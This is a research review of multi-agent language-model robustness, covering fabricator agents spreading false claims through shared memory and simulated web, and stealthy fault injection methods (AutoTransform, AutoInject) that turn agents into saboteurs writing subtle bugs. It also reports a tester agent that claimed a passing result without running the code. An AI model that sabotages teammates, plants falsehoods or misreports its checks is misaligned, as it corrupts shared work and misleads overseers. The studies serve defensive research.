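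Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), a different team from the one behind *NetSafe*, built this kind of repetition into a simulated web in *False Belief Dissemination, Persistence and Mitigation in Multi-Agent Social Networks*. One "fabricator" promoted a false claim to five honest agents, each with its own private memory. In every round, the agents searched the web, read their neighbours' messages and decided whether to accept the claim. The fabricator published an article supporting the claim each round, as did any honest agent that accepted it. Later searches could therefore return an honest agent's article as evidence.

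They tested 540 claims, each of which placed an invented thing in a category. The table shows how often six of the ten models accepted these claims, first when asked directly with no other information, and then as honest agents after ten rounds, averaged over three communication topologies.

| Model | Asked directly | After ten rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 0.0% | 94.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2.2% | 88.1% |
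| Llama 3.3 70B | 5.0% | 68.7% |
| GPT-5.5 | 2.6% | 50.4% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.6% | 39.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.2% | 35.1% |

The weakness therefore persists in models newer than those of 2024, and a model that rejects a claim when alone may well accept it in a group of agents. Larger size did not protect models either, as acceptance among the Qwen models rose from 85.0% at 8 billion parameters to 94.5% at 32 billion.

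These figures don't isolate the effect of persuasion between agents. The direct question leaves out the messages, the web and the memory, so any of them could have caused the increase. An honest agent could find the fabricator's article in the first round, before any other honest agent had said anything. Acceptance also stayed high when honest agents published nothing, so their republished articles were not necessary for agents to accept the claim.

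The claims were also unusually hard to refute because they described things that did not exist, so no background page mentioned them and no model had learned about them. Accepting such a claim is more like believing a news report about an unfamiliar company than giving up a known fact. Even so, the Qwen models accepted 82.4% of the claims that Yu and colleagues classed as impossible, compared with 97.8% of the most plausible. They accepted the fewest claims in mathematics (72.4%) and the most in commerce (98.1%), where new products appear all the time.

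### What happens once a falsehood is in memory?

An agent usually saves a summary or an excerpt of a conversation, and *Memory Is a Derivation* (2026) warns that this record may be treated as established fact in later tasks without reference to the original exchange.

Ju and colleagues tested whether the false answers persist after the chat ends, using retrieval-augmented generation, in which a system searches stored text and adds the closest matches to the model's prompt. They stored the chats and later questioned honest agents outside the chat room. With ten retrieved excerpts, Vicuna agents gave the false answer 40.5% of the time, Llama agents 40.4% and Gemma agents 50.7%. These rates are within about two points of those in the chat itself.

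Removing the source does little at that stage. Yu and colleagues silenced the fabricator after the fifth round but left its articles and the agents' memories in place. Five rounds later, acceptance had changed by no more than 0.8 points in the two small models they tested. When the fabricator kept going, acceptance ended at most 2.6 points higher. Corrections worked better. Articles refuting the claim reduced acceptance from 84.4% to 57.1%, and a correction sent to every honest agent reduced it to 27.8%.

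Some models don't hold on to what a group has told them. *When Agents "Misremember" Collectively* (2026) compares the short-term and long-term effects of group pressure in 13 models. GPT-5's rate of shifting away from the facts fell from 31.03% in the short term to 1.67% in the long term. Claude 3.5 Haiku, Llama 3.1 8B and the Qwen3 models instead turned short-term errors into lasting beliefs.

A memory shared by the whole team makes a false claim more dangerous, because an agent can read the claim, reword it and save it again as if it were new. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Benchmark and Diagnostic Study of Epistemic Admission in Shared Agent Memory*, gave teams of six agents a shared memory and then had a separate agent answer questions from that memory alone. When the memory held a false claim and nothing to contradict it, the separate agent repeated the claim in 97% to 99% of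 tests. It had no other information to draw on, so the important decision is what to let into the memory.

Li and colleagues tested rules meant to count only independent sources, which merged near-identical reports and then required two separate sources. These rules admitted 12% to 31% of false claims but only 5% to 13% of true ones. A rule that admitted only uncontradicted claims from sources labelled authoritative did much better. It kept false answers to 6–9%, compared with 22–47% for the other rules that still let the agent answer questions. But this rule depends on the labels, so it can still admit a false claim that carries an authoritative label.

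### When does discussion correct an error?

Discussion makes some wrong agents right and some right agents wrong. Let a be the share of agents that are right beforehand, c the chance that a wrong agent corrects itself, and e the chance that a right agent goes wrong. Accuracy then changes by

(1 − a)c − ae

which is positive only if c/e is greater than a/(1 − a). When half the agents are right, corrections just have to be likelier than corruptions. When 90% are right, they have to be nine times as likely. A capable group has few errors to fix and many right answers to lose, which may be why *Talk Isn't Always Cheap* reports falling accuracy even in debates where stronger models outnumbered weaker ones.

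In *Misinformation Propagation in Benign Multi-Agent Systems*, Becker, Wahle and colleagues (2026) studied groups in which no agent was trying to deceive the others. Some agents had a misleading passage in their prompts, with no sign that it might be false. The tasks were common-sense puzzles, factual questions and ethical judgements, and the models were Llama 3.3 70B and GLM-4.7-Flash. In the June 2026 version of the paper, misleading passages reduced a single agent's accuracy by 12.9% to 17.2%. When three agents debated and one of them had been misled, accuracy fell by 2.2% to 10.3%.

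This doesn't show that debate itself helps, because the single agent read a misleading passage every time, while two of the three debaters never did. A vote without discussion would also reduce the loss of accuracy. Suppose an agent is right 90% of the time normally and 75% of the time when misled. Misleading a single agent lowers its accuracy by 15 points. If three agents answer independently and vote, misleading one of them lowers the group's accuracy by 2.7 points, from 97.2% to 94.5%.

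Becker and colleagues made this comparison in an October 2026 revision. With one misled agent in three, debate did no better than a majority vote among agents that had the same exposure but answered separately, so the protection came from diluting the bad information. Debate helped only when most agents were misled. That is plausible, because a vote is already right when most agents have the right answer, and discussion can only improve on a vote that would have been wrong.

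The June results also show that most misled agents that began with a wrong answer were not corrected. In groups of five, these agents ended with the right answer in 8.0% of cases when two others had not seen the misleading passage, and in 20.5% when three had not and so formed a well-informed majority. In a group where 80% of agents started out right, even a 20.5% correction rate would be cancelled out if just over 5% of the right agents went wrong.

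#### Voting or consensus?

The rule for choosing a final answer also matters. Becker and colleagues compared a final vote with what they call consensus, where the last speaker's answer becomes the group's. With five Llama agents on the common-sense puzzles, accuracy under voting fell from 93.8% when no agents were misled to 85.7% when all were. Accuracy under consensus varied less, from 72.9% to 75.8%, but its best result was still about ten points below voting's worst. With GLM, the two rules were never more than 2.5 points apart.

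These figures give little reason to prefer consensus. Consensus here also leaves the decision to one agent, and if that agent has been misled, no other agent speaks afterwards to object. Ko, Shin and colleagues (2026), in *Social Dynamics as Critical Vulnerabilities that Undermine Objective Decision-Making in LLM Collectives*, examine a similar arrangement, where a representative agent reads its peers' views and decides for the group. They study four things that can undermine its judgement: pressure to conform, apparent expertise, a dominant speaker and rhetoric.

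Voting is less reliable when agents make the same mistakes. He, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Minority Sentinel*, ran debates among three different models on six benchmarks and found that the minority was right in about a quarter of the cases where the agents disagreed. They attribute this to similar training data, which leads even different models to make some of the same errors.

Copies of one model have even more in common, so an argument that convinces one will probably convince the others. In *The Cost of Consensus*, Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026) tested teams of ten identical agents on hard mathematics and knowledge questions, and found that agents did better correcting their own answers alone than in unguided debate.

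Discussion helps more when an agent can check what it hears. The large gains that Du and colleagues reported were in arithmetic, where a model can follow a correct calculation step by step once another agent has written it out. The honest agents on the simulated web could not check a claim about an invented product in this way. Agreement also doesn't show that any agent checked. *The Consistency Illusion* (2026) reports that after agents debated medical questions, there were fewer detectable contradictions between them, but the reasons they gave were also less similar in meaning.

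## How much damage does one faulty member do to a team's work?

Defective work can reach a team's final product without any persuasion. Huang and colleagues measured this damage in MAS-Resilience. They made one agent at a time faulty in six existing systems, without telling the other agents, and scored the finished product. All the agents in a team ran on the same model, either GPT-3.5 or GPT-4o.

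### Two ways to make an agent faulty

The first method, AutoTransform, rewrites an agent's persona, which the paper calls its profile. A language model works out the agent's task from the profile, lists ways to get that task wrong without attracting attention, and writes a new profile that keeps the old duties but adds these errors. The agent then makes the mistakes itself.

AutoTransform gives little control over the number of mistakes. When Huang and colleagues asked for syntax errors in 20% of the lines of code, GPT-3.5 put them in 1.6% on average. When they asked for 40%, the average was 9.5%, and single results ranged from 0% to 90%. The quality of the profiles also varied. McAllister, Abdidizaji and colleagues (2026) tried AutoTransform with GPT-3.5 for *Smarter Saboteurs, Better Fixers* but abandoned it. Some profiles had such villainous titles that models refused to play the part.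 Others asked for wrong indentation, which isn't stealthy because it stops a Python program from running.

The second method, AutoInject, leaves the agent alone and alters its messages on the way out. It has two settings. P_m is the probability that AutoInject corrupts any given message from the faulty agent, and P_e is the share of lines or sentences in that message that a language model replaces with wrong ones. On average, the corrupted share of the agent's output is

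P_m × P_e

By default, AutoInject corrupts every message the faulty agent sends (P_m = 1.0) and makes a fifth of each one wrong (P_e = 0.2). Any corrected version that the agent sends after another agent reports a problem is therefore corrupted too. In a sample of 80 errors that AutoInject put into code, the most common were wrong indices or ranges (23), wrong calculations (20) and wrong logic (12).

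### What the six teams lost

Huang and colleagues tested teams on four tasks, each scored from 0 to 100. The teams wrote short Python programs (164 problems), answered arithmetic questions with hidden traps (50), translated sentences with ambiguous words (100), and judged which of two chatbot answers was better (80 pairs, scored by agreement with human judgments).

Two systems represented each structure. The linear systems were MetaGPT and Self-collaboration, which has an analyst, a coder and a tester. The flat systems were CAMEL and SPP, in which a single model plays two to five characters. The hierarchical systems were MAD, in which two agents debate before a judge, and AgentVerse, which recruits agents for a task and has a critic review a solver's work. Self-collaboration and SPP did only the programming task.

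| Average score | Linear | Flat | Hierarchical |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, no fault | 55.6 | 54.4 | 53.0 |
| GPT-3.5, AutoTransform | 38.2 | 43.9 | 46.6 |
| GPT-3.5, AutoInject | 38.3 | 40.3 | 48.1 |
| GPT-4o, no fault | 67.2 | 67.5 | 67.8 |
| GPT-4o, AutoTransform | 30.1 | 56.9 | 60.8 |
| GPT-4o, AutoInject | 44.1 | 60.5 | 64.0 |
| Average loss in points | 23.7 | 10.5 | 5.5 |

The structures performed about equally well without a faulty member, so the differences in the last row come almost entirely from how they coped with one. The paper's abstract shows these losses with a per cent sign, but they are points. As a share of normal performance, linear teams lost about 38%, flat teams 18% and hierarchical teams 9%. The conclusion's figures for hierarchical teams, 12.1% and 9.2%, are proportional losses under the two methods with GPT-3.5 alone.

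The worst result came from linear teams running on GPT-4o, the better model. Under AutoTransform, they lost 37 points and ended up below the same teams on GPT-3.5. GPT-3.5 often drifted away from its faulty profile when other agents asked for corrections, while GPT-4o was better at following it. AutoInject does not depend on the agent following a profile, and under it GPT-4o's average loss over the three structures was slightly smaller than GPT-3.5's (11.3 points against 12.1).

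The average loss was 22.6 points for code, 9.9 for mathematics, 5.4 for judging answers and 4.7 for translation. Huang and colleagues attribute the larger losses on code and mathematics to the rigour those tasks demand. The point loss understates the effect on mathematics, because the teams scored only 30 (GPT-3.5) and 54 (GPT-4o) on it to begin with. Relative to their original scores, the teams lost about 31% on code, 24% on mathematics, 10% on judging and 7% on translation.

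Scoring also accounts for some of the gap. One wrong line can make a program fail, but a translation with one wrong word still resembles the reference text and keeps most of its marks. AutoTransform also may not have produced bad translators at all. When Huang and colleagues applied it to a GPT-3.5 agent working alone, the translation score stayed at 68.42, while the code score fell from 58.4 to 3.9.

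That single agent's average over the four tasks fell from 48.0 to 21.7 under AutoTransform, a 55% loss, and to 31.7 under AutoInject, a 34% loss. Linear teams, the worst of the three structures, lost 31% under each method with the same model. Having non-faulty teammates therefore reduced the damage even in a linear team, though only slightly under AutoInject.

Huang and colleagues also had agents build a complete Snake game. A single GPT-3.5 agent wrote a game in which the player could not steer the snake, while CAMEL produced a playable one. When AutoTransform made CAMEL's assistant faulty, the game started but ran at an uncontrollable speed and mixed up the arrow keys. With AutoInject, the game did not run. This example illustrates two kinds of damage, but a single game is little evidence of how often each occurs.

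### Do many small errors hurt more than a few big ones?

Huang and colleagues varied P_m and P_e on the programming task with GPT-3.5 to compare error rates. The scores are averages over the six systems, and the average without a fault was 64.7.

| Share of a corrupted message that is wrong (P_e) | P_m = 0.2 | P_m = 0.4 | P_m = 0.6 | P_m = 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 60.6 | 52.9 | 47.5 | 39.1 |
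| 0.4 | 53.1 | not tested | not tested | 29.9 |
| 0.6 | 53.8 | not tested | not tested | 22.7 |

(The paper prints 48.44 in one place for the cell at top right, but the six scores behind it average 39.1, which agrees with the figure it gives elsewhere.)

They concluded that corrupting more messages does more damage than putting more errors in each message. A fair comparison holds the total amount of error fixed, and only one of the two possible comparisons supports the claim. When errors made up 12% of the agent's output, performance was clearly worse with the errors spread across more messages (47.5) than with them concentrated in fewer (53.8). At 8%, the results were nearly equal (52.9 and 53.1).

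There are good reasons to expect it to hold, though. A message full of errors is easy to notice, and three of the systems did better when P_e rose from 0.4 to 0.6, because other agents asked for corrections. With P_m at 0.2, the corrected version also has a four in five chance of getting through intact. But the last column shows that packing errors into messages does harm when there is no clean message to fall back on.

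Huang and colleagues then compared syntactic errors, which break the rules of the programming language, with semantic errors, which leave code that runs but does the wrong thing. Both tests used the default rates.

| System | Faulty agent | No fault | Semantic errors | Syntactic errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MetaGPT (linear) | Code engineer | 50.0 | 26.8 | 29.3 |
| Self-collaboration (linear) | Coder | 76.2 | 40.9 | 75.6 |
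| CAMEL (flat) | Assistant | 62.2 | 29.3 | 42.7 |
| SPP (flat) | Programmer | 65.2 | 34.8 | 28.7 |
| MAD (hierarchical) | One of two debaters | 62.2 | 53.7 | 67.1 |
| AgentVerse (hierarchical) | Solver | 72.6 | 49.4 | 43.3 |

On average, semantic errors lowered the score to 39.1 and syntactic errors to 47.8. Most of that gap comes from Self-collaboration, which runs its code through an external compiler and so catches nearly every syntactic error. Excluding Self-collaboration shrinks the gap from 8.6 points to 3.4, and SPP and AgentVerse lost more to syntactic errors than to semantic ones. The compiler therefore explains the result better than a general ability of language models to spot bad syntax.

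Semantic errors are dangerous because they don't stop the work. In one case reported by Huang and colleagues, agents rejected a piece of wrong code but accepted it once it had a comment saying the bug was fixed. *When Messages Go Wrong* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested a similar problem, messages that lose some of their content on the way. When a message arrived readable but incomplete, 76.2% of task failures gave no immediate sign of trouble. When the final handover of evidence did not arrive at all, every failure did.

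### Why did some teams improve?

AutoInject raised the score in ten of the 36 combinations of system, task and model, and AutoTransform in one. The largest gain was 12.1%, for MAD using GPT-3.5 to judge answers. Some of these gains are probably noise, because the test sets had 50 to 164 items, but Huang and colleagues describe two ways an extra error can help.

One way an injected error can help is by prompting agents to double check their work. In a CAMEL conversation about computing Fibonacci numbers, the code already contained a mistake that neither agent had noticed, and AutoInject added another just below it. The second agent spotted the new error and asked for a correction, and the first agent fixed both when it rewrote the code. The other way is called divergent thinking. Two debaters running on the same model can get stuck repeating themselves, and a strange answer may break the loop.

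Double checking only works if agents can send work back, and none of the ten gains occurred in a linear system. Someone must also notice the error, which may be why AutoTransform, whose instructions call for stealth, almost never helped.

More conversation did not in itself lead to success. CAMEL's agents averaged 9.3 rounds on programs that passed and 9.8 on programs that failed. With inserted errors, the averages were 8.9 and 11.6, so the agents spent longer on the hard cases and still failed them.

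### Is a faulty manager worse than a faulty worker?

Most of the tests used a faulty worker, such as the coder, but Huang and colleagues also tested faulty versions of the agents that hand out the work. Code scores were lower with these in both CAMEL and MetaGPT. In CAMEL, the score was 25.3 with a faulty user agent, which gives the instructions, and 29.3 with a faulty assistant. In MetaGPT, it was 22.0 with a faulty product manager and 26.8 with a faulty engineer.

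These gaps amount to seven or eight problems out of 164, too few to rule out chance. The paper also attributes all four scores to AutoTransform, but the two worker scores match its AutoInject results. *The Resilience of Multi-Agent Collaboration* (2024), an earlier version of the paper, gives a score of 32.5 for CAMEL's assistant under AutoTransform. Using that score would widen the CAMEL gap to 7.2 points, which would strengthen the claim.

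An experiment with two faulty agents gives better evidence that a faulty planner does more damage than a faulty critic. When AutoTransform made only the solver faulty, AgentVerse scored 16% on a set of 50 mathematics questions. Adding a faulty critic lowered the score to 14% (seven right answers), while adding a faulty planner instead lowered it to 2% (one right answer). With AutoInject, the scores were 14% and 12%, a difference of one question. The direction agrees with what Nöther and colleagues found for a malicious chief executive, probably because in both cases 

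an agent whose job is to follow instructions has little reason to reject them.

### Can the team repair the damage?

Huang and colleagues propose two remedies. The Challenger changes each agent's profile so that the agent can question the results of others. They reason that agents often know enough to spot a mistake but stick to their assigned task. The Inspector is an extra agent that intercepts every message, checks it and corrects it. They tested both remedies on code with GPT-3.5, in one linear and one flat system.

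| System and fault | No remedy | Challenger | Inspector | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-collaboration, no fault | 76.2 | 74.6 | 76.4 | 76.8 |
| Self-collaboration, AutoTransform | 43.3 | 70.7 | 74.4 | 75.0 |
| Self-collaboration, AutoInject | 40.9 | 72.0 | 67.7 | 73.8 |
| CAMEL, no fault | 62.2 | 62.2 | 61.0 | 63.8 |
| CAMEL, AutoTransform | 32.5 | 43.5 | 41.8 | 48.7 |
| CAMEL, AutoInject | 29.3 | 40.2 | 44.2 | 48.6 |

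The paper's headline is a recovery of up to 96.4%. It is the share of the lost performance that both remedies together restored in Self-collaboration under AutoTransform:

(75.0 − 43.3) / (76.2 − 43.3) = 31.7 / 32.9 = 96.4%

The abstract describes this as 96.4% of errors, which is a different quantity because a team can recover its score without correcting every error. The 96.4% figure is also the best of four cases. The same calculation gives 93% for Self-collaboration under AutoInject, but only 55% and 59% for CAMEL, so the remedies restored nearly all of the loss in only one of the two systems.

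The remedies did less well on harder tasks. *MA-Mesh* (Lee, Kim and Woo, 2026) tested the two together on GPT-4.1 mini. When building programs with a graphical interface, the system succeeded 68.1% of the time without faults. Success fell to 47.4% when random changes scrambled the agents' outputs, and to 19.3% when they scrambled the agents' prompts. MetaGPT, which has no such remedies, succeeded 22.6% and 21.6% of the time under the same faults. The remedies therefore helped considerably against scrambled outputs, but apparently not against scrambled prompts.

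The detection figures fit this. On the same task, the system identified 86% of the agents with scrambled outputs but only 29% of those with scrambled prompts. An inspector that reads messages can see garbled text, but an agent with a scrambled prompt may write fluently about the wrong thing. On graduate-level science questions, the two faults did about equal harm, each lowering accuracy from 65.2% to around 52%.

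Lee and colleagues had no incentive to tune these remedies, because they were comparing them with their own method, which replaces failing agents. Their scrambling also differs from the stealthy errors that Huang and colleagues designed the remedies for. Lee and colleagues report that the checking cost about three times as much as the work it checked ($0.155 against $0.049).

### Hierarchy, or just a second worker?

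Huang and colleagues recommend hierarchical systems. They argue that a higher-level agent, such as the judge in a debate, sees several versions of an answer and can discard a bad one. If so, the protection comes from having several versions, which a team could have without a hierarchy.

The experiment did not separate the two. The faulty agent wrote all the code in Self-collaboration, but in MAD it was one of two debaters, and the other was honest. If the judge had ignored the faulty debater, it would still have had the work of one honest GPT-3.5 agent, which scores 58.4 on code when working alone. MAD scored 53.7. Redundancy, meaning a second agent able to supply the same work, is enough to explain such a score.

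AgentVerse, the other hierarchical system, held up much less well. Semantic errors lowered its code score by 23.2 points, the same drop as for the linear MetaGPT, though AgentVerse started from a higher score and so lost a smaller share of it. With only two systems per structure, one unusual system can decide the ranking of structures. MAD and AgentVerse lost the smallest shares of their code scores among the six systems, but two systems picked at random would take the top two places one time in fifteen.

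The averages are also biased against the linear and flat groups. The published figures can be reproduced only by giving equal weight to each system's score on each task. Self-collaboration and SPP were tested only on code, the most fragile task, so code supplies two of the five scores in each linear and flat average but two of the eight in each hierarchical one. The scores under AutoInject with GPT-3.5 are complete enough to correct for this imbalance.

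| Loss in points, GPT-3.5, AutoInject | Linear | Flat | Hierarchical |
|---|---|---|---|
| As published | 17.4 | 14.1 | 4.9 |
| Four tasks weighted equally | 14.4 | 9.7 | 4.9 |
| Code only | 29.3 | 31.7 | 15.9 |
| The other three tasks | 9.4 | 2.4 | 1.2 |

The order survives, but the gaps narrow. On code, flat teams did slightly worse than linear ones, and on everything else they were within about a point of hierarchical ones. (The linear and flat figures in the last row come from a single system each.)

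The paper also defines a hierarchy as a one-way tree, but its examples don't fit that definition, so it is unclear which property of these systems a designer should copy.

Huang and colleagues checked their result on other models. With Llama 3.1 70B, hierarchical systems lost 9.2 points under AutoTransform, flat ones 37.8 and linear ones 61.9. Under AutoInject the losses were 20.5, 40.2 and 35.1, so hierarchical systems again lost the least, but linear ones lost less than flat ones. Huang and colleagues also compared a star of four agents, where one leader coordinates three workers, with a complete graph. In mathematics the star fell from 36% to 30% and 28% under the two methods, and the complete graph from 28% to 20% and 16%. The star therefore lost less, but only by one or two questions out of 50. Yu and colleagues rank the structures differently in *NetSafe*.

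#### A linear team with someone to fix the code

The table of remedies contains evidence against blaming the linear structure. With the Challenger added to its profiles, Self-collaboration lost only 5.5 points on code under AutoTransform and 4.2 under AutoInject, while the hierarchical systems lost 15.9 under AutoInject without any remedy. A few extra sentences in the profiles had made a linear team more resilient than the hierarchical ones, unless the challenges sent work back to the coder, which would mean the team was no longer strictly linear.

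McAllister and colleagues tested this directly by rebuilding the linear MetaGPT pipeline and giving its engineer a fixed, hand-written profile that told it to write subtle bugs. They point out that in the original pipeline, the tester writes a report but no agent changes the code afterwards. They compared this with a version that added a final agent, the fixer, which could act on the tester's report. Messages still ran in one direction only. The table shows the share of the 164 programming problems that each team solved, first with an honest engineer and then with the malicious one.

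| Model | No fixer | With fixer |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 4B | 84.1% → 81.7% | 84.8% → 84.8% |
| Qwen 3.5 9B | 91.5% → 70.7% | 92.7% → 92.1% |
| Qwen 3.5 27B | 97.6% → 43.9% | 97.6% → 97.0% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 62.8% → 54.9% | 62.8% → 59.1% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 84.1% → 56.7% | 83.5% → 78.7% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 84.1% → 60.4% | 83.5% → 81.1% |

The largest Qwen model lost 53.7 points without a fixer and 0.6 with one. Linear teams therefore seem to be brittle largely because no one in them can correct the work. But the fixer is also a second coder, so redundancy could explain the result just as well as correction.

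The malicious Qwen teams solved fewer problems at 27 billion parameters than at 4 billion, because the larger model could follow the instruction to write a subtle bug. Jia, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *MAS-FIRE*, injected 15 types of fault into three systems and likewise found that advanced models were more vulnerable to corrupted prompts, because they follow instructions so strictly. Designs that loop back to revise earlier work neutralised over 40% of the faults that made linear workflows collapse.

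The fixer had an easy job in some respects. The problems were short, the tester and fixer were always honest, and the saboteur did not adapt to them. Sabotage still got through in 19 cases with the larger models. The tester missed the bug in seven of these, the fixer failed to repair it in eleven, and the software misread the tester's report in one. In one of the seven missed cases, the tester had not run the code but reported a passing result for an input on which it failed.

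#### A second path for the same evidence

Zhou and colleagues came closest to isolating the effect of redundancy. They ran 100 web, programming and office tasks on DeepSeek V4 Flash and two Qwen models, and damaged the messages but not the agents. Their sequential system passed a worker's evidence through a verifier to a deciding agent. Their "flat" system added a branch that carried the worker's evidence straight to the deciding agent. In the hierarchical system, a supervisor delegated the task to a worker and checked the result.

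Under faults, the flat system succeeded in 53.0% of runs, the sequential one in 3.3% and the hierarchical one in 3.2%. The hierarchical system's supervisor, with a single worker and a single line of communication, gave no protection. Nearly all of the flat system's advantage appeared when the fault affected the handover of evidence, where its extra branch still held a good copy. When the loss occurred before the worker had any evidence to send, the structures were within 0.7 points of each other.

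The very low scores somewhat overstate the damage, because a run could fail for lack of supporting evidence even when its answer was right. The extra branch protects against a bad message by providing a second copy, but it would not help against a faulty worker, since both paths would carry the same error. That would take a second worker, or a later agent that can work out the answer again. *Re-derivability Decides What a Staged Agent Pipeline Recovers After an Upstream Fault* (2026) identifies a later agent's ability to do this as the deciding factor in recovery. In its four-stage pipeline, each stage sees only the output of the one before. On three of the four models tested, this pipeline did worse than a single direct call to the model even with no fault present.

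None of these experiments varies hierarchy and redundancy independently. Doing so would require, for example, testing a linear team with two coders and a hierarchical team with one coder on the same tasks and with the same fault.

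## Which communication structures contain an attack, and why do studies disagree?

Huang and colleagues found that linear teams were the most fragile, but in *NetSafe*, Yu and colleagues found that a chain was the safest of five structures on simple facts. Yu and colleagues also concluded that more connected groups are less safe, but their figures only weakly support this. Much of the disagreement comes from differences in where the researchers put the bad agent and what they counted as damage.

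### What did NetSafe find?

Yu and colleagues had six GPT-4o-mini agents answer each question alone, then revise their answers nine times, each time after reading their neighbours' latest answers and reasons. One agent was an attacker, told to defend a wrong answer as its own view and to rebut any agent that disagreed. The questions were 153 true-or-false statements of fact, 127 multiple-choice common-sense questions, and 113 school mathematics problems. The researchers ran each test three times, and also ran the tests with no attacker and with two.

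The table shows the honest agents' final joint accuracy, in per cent. Each cell gives the figures for no attacker, one attacker and two attackers.

| Structure | Facts | Common sense | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chain | 93.7 / 84.2 / 81.4 | 65.8 / 65.4 / 63.6 | 87.6 / 83.7 / 82.7 |
| Ring | 91.8 / 78.2 / 71.7 | 64.3 / 61.4 / 55.3 | 88.8 / 83.9 / 79.7 |
| Tree | 92.6 / 75.0 / 63.4 | 62.9 / 57.5 / 42.1 | 87.6 / 83.0 / 68.1 |
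| Star (with an outer ring) | 92.9 / 66.8 / 57.0 | 66.7 / 53.5 / 39.0 | 89.4 / 84.8 / 73.2 |
| Complete graph | 93.5 / 80.4 / 58.5 | 63.8 / 58.3 / 40.9 | 89.4 / 85.8 / 73.5 |

On facts, a single attacker lowered the chain's score by 9.5 points and the star's by 26.1, compared with the same structures without an attacker. The order of the structures between these two is less certain. Yu and colleagues give the variance between runs as about 10⁻³. If that is on a scale from 0 to 1, a single run typically differs from the average by about 3 points, and the difference between two three-run averages has a standard error of about 2.6 points. The star's deficit is much larger than this error, but the chain's lead over the complete graph is only 3.8 points.

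The attack reduced accuracy on facts far more with Claude 3 Haiku, an older and smaller model. Accuracy ended at 28.6% in the chain and 9.4% in the star, well below the 50% expected from guessing, but the chain still did best and the star worst.

With an attacker present, the complete graph did best in mathematics and the tree worst, but the gap between them was about three problems. The complete graph was also among the best without an attacker. The attacker lowered the score by between 3.5 and 4.9 points in every structure, so structure made hardly any difference to the damage. Agents can check a calculation for themselves, which may be why a persistent wrong answer did so little harm.

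The attacker was also less persistent than its instructions required. In the first version of the paper, Yu and colleagues report that the attacker's accuracy on facts rose by an average of 36.2 points in the second round and settled at around 50%. An attacker that kept giving wrong answers might have done more damage.

#### Adding attackers

When a second attacker was added, the complete graph lost another 21.9 points on facts and dropped from second place to fourth, while the chain lost only 2.8 points. On mathematics, the complete graph's accuracy fell from 89.4% with no attackers to 44.3% with five attackers and one honest agent.

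The attackers' positions may partly explain the chain's resilience. In Yu and colleagues' two printed examples with two attackers, the attackers are the first two agents. If they used the same numbering in the chain, the second attacker was between the first and all the honest agents, so only one honest agent was in direct contact with an attacker. In the complete graph, by contrast, two attackers supply two fifths of what every honest agent reads, up from one fifth with one attacker.

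The same numbering would put the tree's attackers at the root and at the agent below it that has two agents of its own. Those two lower agents would then receive messages only from an attacker. This would explain why the tree fell to last place, at 68.1%, when it had been close to the other structures on mathematics.

#### Adding honest agents

Yu and colleagues also concluded that adding honest agents helps little and can do harm, which they call a "security bottleneck". As evidence, they report that the star's accuracy on facts went from 75.03% to 74.88% and then 71.1% as the number of honest agents grew. But 75.03% is the tree's score with five honest agents, and the star's was 66.80%. They also describe 74.88% as the star's peak, which contradicts a starting score of 75.03%.

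Measured from the correct starting point, the star's score rose 8.1 points and then fell 3.8. The tree's series also starts from the wrong score, that of the ring. Measured from its own starting score, the tree rose from 75.0% to 83.9% and then slipped to 82.6%. Extra honest agents therefore helped in both structures, though the largest groups did slightly worse than the middle-sized ones. Some of the tree's gain may come from new agents joining far from the attacker, which raises the average even if no other agent changes its answer.

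### Are more connected groups less safe?

With one attacker, the complete graph scored higher on facts than the ring, the tree and the star, even though it has every possible link. Its advantage over the ring disappears when each is compared with its own attacker-free run. A layered network of six agents, which presumably has more links than a chain, ended at 85.2%, slightly above the chain. A star with two centres ended at 81.2%, far above the ordinary star, but its scores are all multiples of 1/85, which suggests that this test used only 17 statements.

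Yu and colleagues tested whether properties of the graph could predict its safety. They ranked the five structures by each property and by final accuracy, then compared the rankings using Kendall's tau:

τ = (C − D) / (n(n − 1)/2)

Here n is the number of structures, C is the number of pairs that are in the same order in both rankings, and D is the number in opposite orders. Five structures make ten pairs. A tau of 1 means the rankings agree completely, and −1 means one is the reverse of the other.

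Tau for network efficiency, which measures how few steps separate the agents, was −0.20 on facts, −0.40 on common sense and 0.80 on mathematics, an average of 0.07. The value for facts means that the more efficient structure was less safe in six pairs out of ten, close to the five expected by chance. The value for mathematics is high mostly because well-connected groups were better at mathematics to begin with. It falls to about 0.1 if the structures are ranked by how much accuracy they lost to the attacker.

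The attacker's eigenvector centrality, which Yu and colleagues calculated, did predict the ranking. An agent scores highly on this measure if its neighbours also score highly. Accuracy was lower when the attacker was more central, with a tau of −0.90 on both facts and common sense. No stronger value was possible, because the ring and the complete graph tie on centrality. Five structures is a small sample, but only two of the 120 possible accuracy rankings would fit the pattern that well.

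Yu and colleagues dismissed centrality for its "no or even negative correlation" with safety, although one would expect a measure of danger to correlate negatively with safety. They preferred their own measure, attack path vulnerability, which had an average tau of 0.37. The paper reports a tau of 0.70 for that measure on facts, but the published values give −0.70. Yu and colleagues seem to have reversed the sign for attack path vulnerability, since it also measures danger, but not for centrality. If the sign were reversed for centrality too, its average tau would be 0.57, higher than that of attack path vulnerability.

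Comparing structures is also difficult because changing the structure changes the volume of communication unless the experimenter fixes a budget, as *Reliability-Contagion Feasibility in LLM Multi-Agent Networks* (2026) points out. In *NetSafe*, the agents in the chain send ten messages per round in total, and those in the complete graph send thirty. An agent at the end of the chain reads one other answer per round, while every agent in the complete graph reads five.

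### Where was the attacker?

The values for attack path vulnerability show where the attacker is. The measure is based on whether, for each ordered pair of agents, the attacker sends or relays the message along a shortest route from the first to the second. Six agents make 6 × 5 = 30 ordered pairs. The attacker is always the first agent in five of these, so its position affects only how many of the other routes pass through it.

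- **Chain:** no other routes pass through an agent at the end, which gives 5/30 = 0.167, the published value. The next agent along would give 13/30.
- **Tree:** the root has three agents on one side and two on the other, so 2 × 3 × 2 = 12 routes pass through it. Adding its own five gives 17/30 = 0.567, again the published value.
- **Star:** with an outer ring, ten ordered pairs of outer agents are not neighbours, and all of them can reach each other through the hub. This gives 15/30 = 0.500, as published.

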